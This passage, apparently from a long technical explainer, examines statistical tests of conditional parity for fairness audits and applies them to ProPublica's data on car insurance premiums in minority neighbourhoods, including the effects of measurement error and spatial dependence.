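Simulations with 1,000 people varied how strongly A directly influenced the ranking. Condor gave high p-values when there was no direct influence, and low or borderline ones otherwise. Partial distance correlation, an older method, rejected parity in nearly every setting, even without direct influence. The comparison with the KCI test is harder to interpret because, in one setting, the data are generated with Z independent of A, while the discussion of results treats Z as containing all the information in A. The KCI test is judged worse for its result in that setting, but whether a method should find bias there depends on which description is right.

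Ferrara and colleagues ran a more informative control with real data. They built rankings from two widely used data sets: Adult, with 48,842 people from a US census, and COMPAS, with 6,172 criminal defendants. When they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, Condor found no dependence, but the KCI test and partial distance correlation detected it. Condor's score is very similar to a kernel covariance statistic, so its advantage probably comes from resampling A instead of approximating the null distribution. Random noise is also the easiest attribute to resample. The results are p-values for individual settings, not error rates over many repetitions, so they give little information about how often Condor raises false alarms.

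They then treated the recorded outcomes in five data sets, each covering between 1,044 and 50,000 people, as rankings. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race showed a direct influence in the Adult data. The ranking there is each person's recorded income category, so the result concerns incomes in the census, not the behaviour of an algorithm.

### Measuring the gap directly

The optimal-transport measures of Ghassemi and colleagues give the size of a disparity in the units of X. At each level z, the auditor computes a distance d(z) between the two groups' output distributions, then takes a weighted average,

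Σ_z q(z) d(z).

In a hypothetical loan process, men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher than women's at every income level, so the weighted average of these gaps is 0.20 for any choice of weights.

They define a second measure, the transport cost of turning one group's distribution over the levels into the other's. Moving probability within a level costs d(z), and moving it between levels has infinite cost. In the loan process, 10 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women have high incomes, so every plan moves some probability between levels and the measure is infinite. For training, Ghassemi and colleagues replace the infinite cost with a large finite one, but the result mixes differences in income with differences in treatment, so the weighted average is better for an audit.

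Both measures require a protected attribute with two values, levels of Z that occur in both groups, and several records at each level, so the auditor has to bin a continuous Z. Neither measure includes a significance test. With 50 people per group at some level and a true approval rate of 50 percent in both, the observed gap averages 8 percentage points by chance. The auditor can shuffle the group labels within levels to estimate the average gap expected under parity.

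The measures mainly serve to train fairer models. On four data sets, Ghassemi and colleagues found that penalizing these gaps generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than existing methods. A model that used only the legitimate factor achieved full parity but predicted much worse.

Their analysis of a rival penalty, derived from Daudin's criterion, also shows why covariance is a poor measure of the size of a disparity. For yes-or-no decisions without a conditioning variable, the penalty equals π(1 − π) times the gap in approval rates, where π is one group's share of the applicants. A 20-point gap gives a penalty of 0.05 if the groups are equally large and 0.018 if one group makes up a tenth of the applicants.

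| Method | What the auditor estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation within levels of Z | nothing | exact p-value |
| KCI test | X and A given Z | p-value |
| Fair dummies | A given Z | p-value |
| Inverse conditional permutation | Z given A | p-value |
| Condor | X and A given Z | score from 0 to 1 and p-value |
| Weighted average of gaps | distribution of X in each group and level | gap in the units of X |

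### What a rejection shows

If the test controls its false alarm rate, a rejection is evidence that X depends on A given the chosen Z, but not that the dependence is large. For example, with 50,000 applicants in each group, a gap of one percentage point in approval rates (51 versus 50 percent) gives a p-value of about 0.002.

A kernel statistic is a squared norm, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. To find out, the auditor can plot each group's average residual of X against Z. If the averages are equal, the difference may be in the spread of the scores.

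The cause is hardest to establish. Ferrara and colleagues try to identify it by combining Condor with an ordinary independence test. If X depends on A overall but not given Z, they conclude that A acts through Z. If X still depends on A given Z, they conclude that A influences the ranking directly. They describe independence overall with dependence given Z as "causally impossible".

The hypothetical loan process is a counterexample, because women's higher incomes exactly offset their worse treatment at each income level. The proof assumes that causally connected variables are always statistically dependent, so it does not account for such cancellation. An auditor who dismissed this pattern as impossible would miss real discrimination.

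The conclusion about direct influence is also uncertain, because an unrecorded factor can produce the same pattern. In Kruskal's Berkeley example, committees that favour state residents could admit men and women to the same department at different rates without considering sex. Ferrara and colleagues' stated assumptions do not rule out such a factor.

### What a non-rejection shows

A high p-value may only mean that the audit was too small. The table gives the approximate power of a two-sided test, at the 5 percent level, that compares two groups' approval rates at one value of Z when the true rate is 50 percent in one group and higher in the other.

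| True gap | Power, 100 people per group | Power, 400 people per group | People per group for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | 29% | 1,565 |
| 10 points | 29% | 81% | 390 |
| 20 points | 83% | over 99% | 93 |

An audit of 200 people misses a 10-point gap in approval rates about seven times in ten. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Unequal groups reduce the power further. If only 20 of the 200 belong to the group with the lower approval rate, the power against a 10-point gap is about 14 percent. A kernel test is also sensitive to many other kinds of difference, so it would usually have less power against a simple gap in rates.

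Lai and Guan found the same effect on real data. They measured violations of equalized odds with the kernel partial correlation (KPC), which is 0 under parity and 1 if A determines X once Z is known. Approval rates of 60 and 50 percent in two equally large groups give a KPC of only 0.01. They tested ordinary models and models trained with their own fairness method, each on 100 random splits of the data.

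| Data | Records tested | KPC, ordinary model | Splits rejected | KPC, fairer model | Splits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, one racial share | about 800 | 0.130 | 68% | 0.016 | 10% |
| Crime, three racial shares | about 800 | 0.259 | 100% | 0.054 | 37% |
| ACS Income | 40,000 | 0.073 | 100% | 0.025 | 80% |
| Adult | about 19,500 | 0.042 | 93% | 0.010 | 13% |
| COMPAS | about 2,100 | 0.046 | 41% | 0.008 | 4% |

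The ordinary models for Adult and COMPAS have almost the same KPC, but the test rejected the Adult model in 93 percent of splits and the COMPAS model in 41 percent. The Adult sample is about nine times as large, which probably explains most of the difference. The test rejected the fairer COMPAS model no more often than it should reject a perfectly fair one. A regulator who relied on the test alone would therefore have cleared that model, even though a separate measure of differences in error rates had only fallen from 0.858 to 0.471.

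Romano and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no known way to certify exact equalized odds, or to bound the violation precisely, when predictions are numerical or have more than two classes. They suggest supplementing the test by having the model output a set of possible answers that provably contains the true one with at least 90 percent probability in each group. This guarantee holds at any sample size if the records are independent and come from one distribution. The sets may still be larger, and so less useful, for one group than for another.

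### Tolerance margins

To support a claim of fairness, an auditor can reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the gap is at least ε, the margin in ε-conditional parity, and the auditor looks for evidence that it is smaller. For a difference in approval rates, a simple test at the 5 percent level is to compute a 90 percent confidence interval and check whether it lies entirely between −ε and ε.

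Suppose the model approves 51 percent of 400 people in one group and 50 percent of 400 in the other. The interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +7 percentage points, so the auditor can conclude that the gap is below 10 points, but not that it is below 5. With 50,000 people per group, the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the auditor could reject exact parity and also conclude that the gap is well below 5 points. A small audit gives a wide interval, so having little data makes it harder for the company to show that the gap is small, whereas it would make a test of exact parity easier to pass.

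The auditor must set the margin before the audit and cannot derive it from statistics. For a continuous Z, the auditor must also decide whether the margin applies to the average gap or to the gap at every value of Z. Suppose a bank has a 20-point gap among the poorest tenth of applicants and none among the rest. Its average gap is 2 points, so with a 5-point margin it would pass an audit of the average but fail an audit of each income level.

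### Testing many models and groups

An auditor who checks three models for four protected attributes runs twelve tests, and must correct for this to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent. The Bonferroni correction tests each hypothesis at 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.0044 and 0.02, Holm's method rejects two hypotheses and Bonferroni rejects only one.

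A resampling test must draw enough artificial data sets for its p-value to reach the Bonferroni threshold. With 199, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200 = 0.005, which is above the threshold, so no result could pass, however strong the disparity. The test needs at least 239, and several thousand would make the p-value more stable.

The auditor can let A be the whole list of attributes instead of testing each one separately. This takes only one test per model and also covers combinations of attributes, but it has lower power against a disparity in a single attribute. After a rejection, the auditor still has to find out which groups are affected, and those follow-up comparisons need their own correction for multiple testing.

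## Car insurance prices and minority neighbourhoods

Researchers have repeatedly applied conditional independence tests to ProPublica's insurance data since 2017. Most of the tests rejected parity for most insurers and states. It is less clear whether those insurers charge minority areas more than the risk there justifies, because the tests rely on an imperfect measure of risk and treat neighbouring zip codes as independent.

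### How ProPublica compared prices with risk

ProPublica asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C. for insurers' payouts by zip code, and only four states supplied them. The premiums are for liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage that a driver causes to others. They came from Quadrant, a commercial data firm, which provided 30 million quotes for 44 driver profiles. The main analysis uses only the 30-year-old teacher with the Camry, but the other profiles gave similar results.

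For each insurer, ProPublica fitted two flexible curves predicting premiums from average loss, one for minority zip codes and one for all others. It then divided the average prediction for minority areas by the average for the others, using only zip codes with an average loss above $250 ($200 in Illinois). A ratio of 1.10 means minority areas paid 10 percent more at similar risk.

| | California | Illinois | Missouri | Texas |
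|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of payouts | 2007–2011 | 2012–2014 | 2011–2015 | 2011–2015 |
| Zip codes with quotes | 1,816 | 1,413 | 1,009 | 2,023 |
| Definition of a minority area | "underserved" | over 50% minority | over 50% minority | over 66% minority |
| Companies with a gap of about 10% or more | 8 of 21 | 33 of 34 | 21 of 25 | 9 of 18 |

The eight Californian companies belong to three groups: Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA. In Illinois the gap was about the same at every level of risk. In the other states it appeared only in the riskiest areas, where premiums rose with risk in minority neighbourhoods but stayed roughly flat in whiter ones.

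According to Consumer Reports (2017), car insurance also takes up a larger share of household income in mostly minority zip codes (11 percent) than in mostly white ones (5 percent). That difference reflects incomes as well as prices, so it does not show that insurers overcharge.

### The replies

The insurers that answered ProPublica generally disputed the findings. The Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, replied that insurers do not collect information on race and so do not discriminate by it. But zip code can stand in for race, so insurers could still discriminate indirectly. Nationwide and Allstate said that they follow state law. USAA pointed to congestion, which causes accidents, and to crime, which leads to car thefts. Neither point explains the gap well, because accidents due to congestion already count towards average loss and liability insurance does not cover the theft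 of the driver's own car.

The California Department of Insurance made the stronger objection that one insurer's losses in a zip code may differ a lot from the average for all insurers. ProPublica conceded this but thought such differences were unlikely to produce a consistent pattern of higher prices in minority areas. The Illinois regulator called the method incomplete and oversimplified, and the Texas regulator said it was reviewing the analysis. Geico and the Missouri regulator did not respond.

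### Results by insurer

Ritov and colleagues ran a kernel test for each of nine insurers in California, first with the percentage of minority residents as the protected attribute A, then with the state's "underserved" label. The label applies to 145 of the 1,648 zip codes in their data. These 145 are at least two-thirds minority and have a below-median income and many uninsured drivers. The last column adds ProPublica's ratios for the companies in each group.

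| Insurer | p-value, minority percentage | p-value, "underserved" | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Berkshire Hathaway (Geico) | 0.488 | 0.456 | 1.03 |
| Farmers | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.07 |
| Liberty Mutual | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.12–1.33 |
| Mercury | 0.925 | 0.648 | 1.02 |
| Nationwide | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.10–1.14 |
| Progressive | < 0.001 | 0.365 | 1.05–1.07 |
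| State Farm | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.06 |
| USAA | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.18–1.19 |

The test rejected parity for seven of the nine insurers on the percentage and for six on the label. It also rejected parity on the percentage for all 15 insurers tested in Illinois and all eight in Texas, each time with p < 0.001. Multiple testing does not explain these results, because the Bonferroni threshold for all 41 tests across the two Californian series and the other two states is 0.0012.

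The two insurers that passed in California, Geico and Mercury, have ratios close to 1, which is consistent with their test results. Allstate's p-values are as low as Liberty Mutual's, but Allstate charged about 2 percent less in risky minority areas than in comparable areas, while one Liberty Mutual company charged a third more. A regulator who saw only the p-values would treat these two insurers alike. The ratio covers only risky zip codes and compares only averages, so the test may have detected a difference in Allstate's prices that the ratio misses.

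Ritov and colleagues left Chicago out of the Illinois tests because insurers must charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums* notes that many insurers charge the same premium everywhere in Chicago, and that this premium is higher than in suburbs of similar risk. If the city has a larger minority share than those suburbs, an audit that pools the city and suburbs will find a racial disparity even for an insurer whose prices do not vary within the city.

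Ritov and colleagues also estimated the size of the disparity in dollars for Garrison, a USAA company. They predicted the property damage premium from risk. White customers paid on average $1.54 less than predicted, and minority customers $1.65 more. The $3.19 gap is small compared with the standard deviation of these differences within each group, which is $25.70 for white customers and $29.20 for minority customers. The calculation assumes that Garrison insures equally many cars in every zip code, which Ritov and colleagues call "clearly unrealistic". It also averages over people, many of whom live in mixed areas, so it should give a smaller gap than a comparison of mostly minority areas with the rest.

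They then proposed a correction for a company that does not know its customers' race. Part of the premium would depend on the racial make-up of the zip code, and another part would be random. In their calculation, this gives both groups an average difference of zero and a standard deviation of $29.80. The correction works partly by making white customers' premiums more erratic, which customers and regulators might well reject.

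### Progressive and the choice of cut-off

Progressive failed the test on minority percentage but passed on the "underserved" label. To find out why, Ritov and colleagues replaced the label with a cut-off that counted a zip code as minority if its minority share was at least q.

| Cut-off q | p-value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.297 |
| 20% | 0.778 |
| 30% | 0.698 |
| 40% | 0.002 |
| 50% | < 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.010 |
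| 70% | 0.110 |
| 80% | 0.061 |
| 90% | 0.009 |

At the 5 percent level, Progressive fails at four cut-offs, all at 40 percent or higher, and passes at the other five. Parity for the percentage implies parity for any label computed from it, as with a cut-off on a credit score. The reverse does not hold, because the label ignores differences between areas on the same side of the cut-off.

The choice of cut-off for minority share can hide a disparity or reverse its direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, among areas with the same level of risk, minority shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. An insurer charges $460 where the share is between one-third and two-thirds, and $400 elsewhere. With a cut-off at 50 percent, a third of the areas on each side pay $460, so the two price distributions are identical and no test can detect a difference. Areas above the cut-off pay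 $30 more on average than those below it if the cut-off is one-third, and $30 less if it is two-thirds.

Progressive's p-values don't necessarily reflect a pattern like this. Moving the cut-off also changes the sizes of the two groups, which affects the test's power. Some of the variation is probably chance, and the regression of the label on risk may be less accurate at some cut-offs than at others. After a Holm correction for nine tests, only the results at 40 and 50 percent remain significant. If the p-values are correct, these two results are enough to reject parity for the percentage itself.

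The "underserved" label is more complicated because it also depends on income and uninsured drivers. Only a third of the zip codes with a minority share above 60 percent carry the label, so comparing zip codes by label makes differences by race harder to see. An insurer that charges more in poor areas regardless of race could also satisfy parity for the minority percentage but violate it for the label.

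An auditor who can choose the cut-off for a minority neighbourhood after seeing the results can often get the desired verdict. It is therefore better to test the percentage of minority residents directly. Graphs and legal reports may still need a cut-off, which the auditor should fix in advance. ProPublica used a lower cut-off in Illinois and Missouri so that the minority group would be large enough.

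### Shuffled premiums

Ritov and colleagues did not check how often their test gives false alarms on data like these. Maia Polo, Sun and Banerjee introduced a way to check this in *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases* (2023). They sorted zip codes into 20 classes of similar risk and shuffled the premiums within each class, leaving minority status unchanged. Later audits shuffled premiums separately for each company and state.

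Suppose one risk class contains four zip codes. Premiums are $440 and $500 in the two minority areas and $400 and $420 in the two white areas, so the difference between the averages is $60. After shuffling, each premium is equally likely to land in any of the four areas, so the gap averages zero over all possible orders. The shuffled data keep each insurer's actual prices and the rough relation between price and risk, but minority status no longer provides any information about premiums beyond the risk class.

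Maia Polo and colleagues used this check mainly to evaluate their own method, the Rao-Blackwellized Predictor Test (RBPT). The test first trains a model to predict premiums from minority status and risk. At each level of risk, it then averages the predictions for minority and other areas, weighted by how common each is at that level. If minority status helps predict premiums even when risk is known, the averaged predictions should be less accurate than the original ones.

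Under parity, averaging the model's predictions across areas with the same risk cannot increase their mean squared error around the true average premium. Suppose the true average premium at some risk is $400 for everyone, but the model predicts $420 for minority areas, which are a quarter of the total, and $390 for the rest. The model's mean squared error is 0.25 × 400 + 0.75 × 100 = 175. The averaged prediction is $397.50, with a squared error of 6.25. The statistic is therefore negative on average under parity, which makes the test less likely to flag an insurer wrongly but also less likely to detect real disparities.

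Maia Polo and colleagues compared several methods at a significance level of 10 percent. RBPT and RBPT2, a variant that learns the averaged prediction with a second regression, controlled false alarms better than the others, which included the GCM and tests that redraw or permute minority status. With the real premiums, the evidence of disparity was strongest in Illinois under every method, followed by Texas, Missouri and California.

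Pogodin and colleagues repeated the exercise with kernel tests at a level of 5 percent. The KCI test and its variant SplitKCI, which splits the training data, both kept to that level. CIRCE, which residualizes only one variable, was slightly less accurate. RBPT2 rejected less than 5 percent of the time, and Pogodin and colleagues derived a correction for its negative average that adds back the squared difference between the original and averaged predictions. In the example, this squared difference averages 168.75, exactly the amount by which averaging reduced the squared error.

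With the real premiums, RBPT and RBPT2 rejected parity in Illinois, Missouri and Texas but not in California. The corrected RBPT2 rejected it in all four states, as did the KCI test, SplitKCI, CIRCE and the GCM. The uncorrected RBPT2 thus did not reject parity in California because it is conservative.

He and Sutherland applied three earlier sequential tests and their own sequential KCI test, which bets against parity as records arrive. They ran each test 50 times for each company in each state, and took a majority vote among the companies in a state.

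| Test | Premiums shuffled within risk classes | Real premiums |
|---|---|---|
| KCI and SplitKCI | false alarm rate close to the 5% level | reject in all four states |
| CIRCE | slightly less accurate than KCI | rejects in all four states |
| GCM | more false alarms than RBPT | rejects in all four states |
| RBPT2 | rate below the 5% level | rejects in all but California |
| Sequential KCI | few false alarms in all four states | power equal to or above that of the other sequential tests |
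| e-CRT (sequential) | false alarms fairly well controlled | low power |
| DAVT and EC2ST (sequential) | rate near 100% | rejections uninformative |

The majority vote makes the sequential results hard to compare with the others. Suppose there are 21 companies and each test has a false alarm rate of 20 percent, independently of the rest. A majority would then reject only about once in a thousand times, which hides the fact that each test's error rate is four times the intended 5 percent. If each test's false alarm rate were 70 percent, a majority would reject 97 percent of the time. Because the vote pushes rates towards 0 or 100 percent, sequential KCI's individual tests may be less conservative than the state-level rates suggest.

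Power is also hard to judge on the real premiums, because nobody knows which insurers violate parity. Rejecting parity is correct only if the disparity exists. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a ground truth and compare their results with ProPublica's. ProPublica used the same premiums and the same measure of risk, so any error in these would affect both analyses.

### The 2017 p-values reconsidered

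The shuffled data make it less likely that the 2017 results are false alarms caused by imprecise regressions. With a single conditioning variable and premiums that follow risk only loosely, the KCI test raised no more false alarms than its significance level allows. Geico and Mercury's high p-values are also evidence against this explanation. The tests of all nine Californian insurers used the same minority shares and risks, so an error in the regression of minority share on risk would have affected all of them, though its effect also depends on each insurer's premiums.

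This is only partly reassuring. Pogodin and colleagues tested a yes-or-no minority label, while most of the 2017 tests used a percentage, which is harder to predict from risk. The one-sided statistic that Ritov and colleagues describe also still doesn't match its null distribution. Shuffling may make the problem easier, because it removes any trend in premiums within a risk class. More importantly, it creates data in which risk classes account for all of the relation between premiums and minority status, so it cannot show what happens when the recorded risk differs from the true risk.

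### When risk is measured with error

Let R be the true risk of a zip code, with variance 1, and let the premium X and the minority share A each equal R plus independent noise, on suitable scales. Given R, only the unrelated noises remain, so X ⊥ A | R holds and the insurer prices fairly. But the auditor sees only Z = R + U, where the measurement error U is independent of everything else and has variance 0.25. If all the variables are normal, the best prediction of R from Z is 0.8Z, and what remains of R has variance

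1 − 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

This remainder is part of both X and A, so their covariance given Z is 0.2. If the noises in X and A have variance 1, the conditional correlation is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. An ordinary correlation test at the 5 percent level would detect this correlation 80 percent of the time with about 280 zip codes, and almost always with 1,648.

Perfect regressions do not help, because X and A really are dependent given Z, and adding zip codes only makes the rejection more certain. Having more claims in each zip code does help. If the error comes from chance variation in claims, doubling the years of data halves the error variance to 0.125 and reduces the remaining covariance to 0.11.

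The error can be large in small areas. Suppose one insured car in 20 causes a claim each year and every claim costs $4,000, so the true average loss is $200. A zip code with 500 insured cars produces about 125 claims in five years. Chance alone moves that number by about 9 percent, or $18 in average loss. With 50,000 cars, the error is less than $2. Real claims also vary in cost, which adds to the error.

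This could explain some of the pattern ProPublica found outside Illinois. A very high average loss in a small rural area is often partly bad luck, so a sensible insurer would not raise the premium to match. In a large city area, the same figure is more likely to reflect true risk. If the small areas are mostly white and the large ones mostly minority, premiums will rise with measured risk in minority areas and stay flat in white ones. California allows insurers to group sparsely populated zip codes, which tend to be whiter, with neighbouring ones. ProPublica found that insurers often assigned these groups a lower risk than the state's figures implied. This may be a hidden discount for white areas, a reasonable way to smooth out chance, or some of both. California's loss figures already include an adjustment for small populations, which makes chance a weaker explanation there. Chance also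 does not easily explain the results in Illinois, where the gap appeared at every level of risk.

Other errors are systematic. Average loss covers all drivers in a zip code, not only safe 30-year-old teachers. It also rises with the amount of coverage people buy, since a larger policy can pay out more for the same accident. Only California capped the payouts at minimum coverage to remove this effect. If drivers in white areas of the other three states buy more coverage, average losses there overstate their accident risk. The fixed quotes then look low there relative to the recorded risk, and drivers in minority areas seem to pay a surcharge. California, with its capped payouts, had the weakest evidence of disparity, although it also regulates insurers more strictly.

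ProPublica was able to check the risk measure for one insurer, Nationwide, whose 2015 filing included its own losses by zip code. The correlation between these losses and the state's figures was only 0.43. If both are equally good measures of true risk and their errors are independent, each leaves 57 percent of the variance of true risk unexplained, compared with 20 percent in the example above.

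When ProPublica replaced the state's figures with Nationwide's own, the gap for Allied, a Nationwide company, rose from 14 to 21 percent. ProPublica reads this as evidence against the objection that insurers' private data justify their prices. It does count against the idea that Nationwide simply priced by its own past losses. But one company has fewer claims than the whole industry, so its figures contain more chance variation. If minority areas are riskier on average, that variation would also widen the gap.

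Measurement error can also hide discrimination. If minority areas are safer than others, the leftover covariance is negative and can offset a real surcharge. An auditor with yearly data could estimate the measurement error by comparing average losses in odd and even years, then calculate how much of the disparity that error could explain.

### Neighbouring areas and repeated records

The tests also assume independent records, but neighbouring zip codes often share a price, because insurers set premiums by territory. They tend to have similar minority shares too. Suppose the zip codes form groups of m, and within each group the residuals of X have correlation ρ_X and those of A have correlation ρ_A. For a simple covariance test, dependence within groups multiplies the variance of the average residual product under parity by

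1 + (m − 1) ρ_X ρ_A.

If groups of eight zip codes have identical residuals, the factor is 8, and the 1,648 zip codes are in effect only 206 independent records. A test that ignores this and aims for a 5 percent false alarm rate would give false alarms 49 percent of the time.

Pooling insurers creates a similar problem. The 98,441 quotes cover about 6,000 zip codes, so each zip code appears about 16 times with the same risk and minority share. If the premium residuals of different insurers in a zip code have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, and the false alarm rate is about 40 percent. Maia Polo and colleagues and Pogodin and colleagues both pooled the insurers when they tested each state's real premiums. Their shuffled data came from one company at a time, so the KCI test's 5 percent false alarm rate does not apply to the pooled tests that rejected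 parity in all four states. Ritov and colleagues tested each insurer separately, which avoided the repetition but not the dependence between neighbouring zip codes.

Shuffling individual premiums cannot reveal this second problem either, because it separates each premium from its neighbours. An auditor could instead shuffle whole territories of similar risk and size, or give all zip codes in a territory the same random sign in the wild bootstrap. The auditor should also keep each territory's records together when splitting the data into training and test sets. These changes would reduce the number of independent records and probably raise many p-values, but the test might still detect a strong, widespread disparity such as the one in Illinois.

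The data also cannot show how insurers treat individual drivers, because every quote is for the same teacher with excellent credit. The analysis therefore misses any disparity that arises because insurers charge more for a poor credit score or certain occupations. It also gives a village the same weight as a city district with 50,000 cars. Weighting zip codes by the number of insured cars would bring the result closer to what people pay and give less influence to the small areas where measured risk is least reliable.
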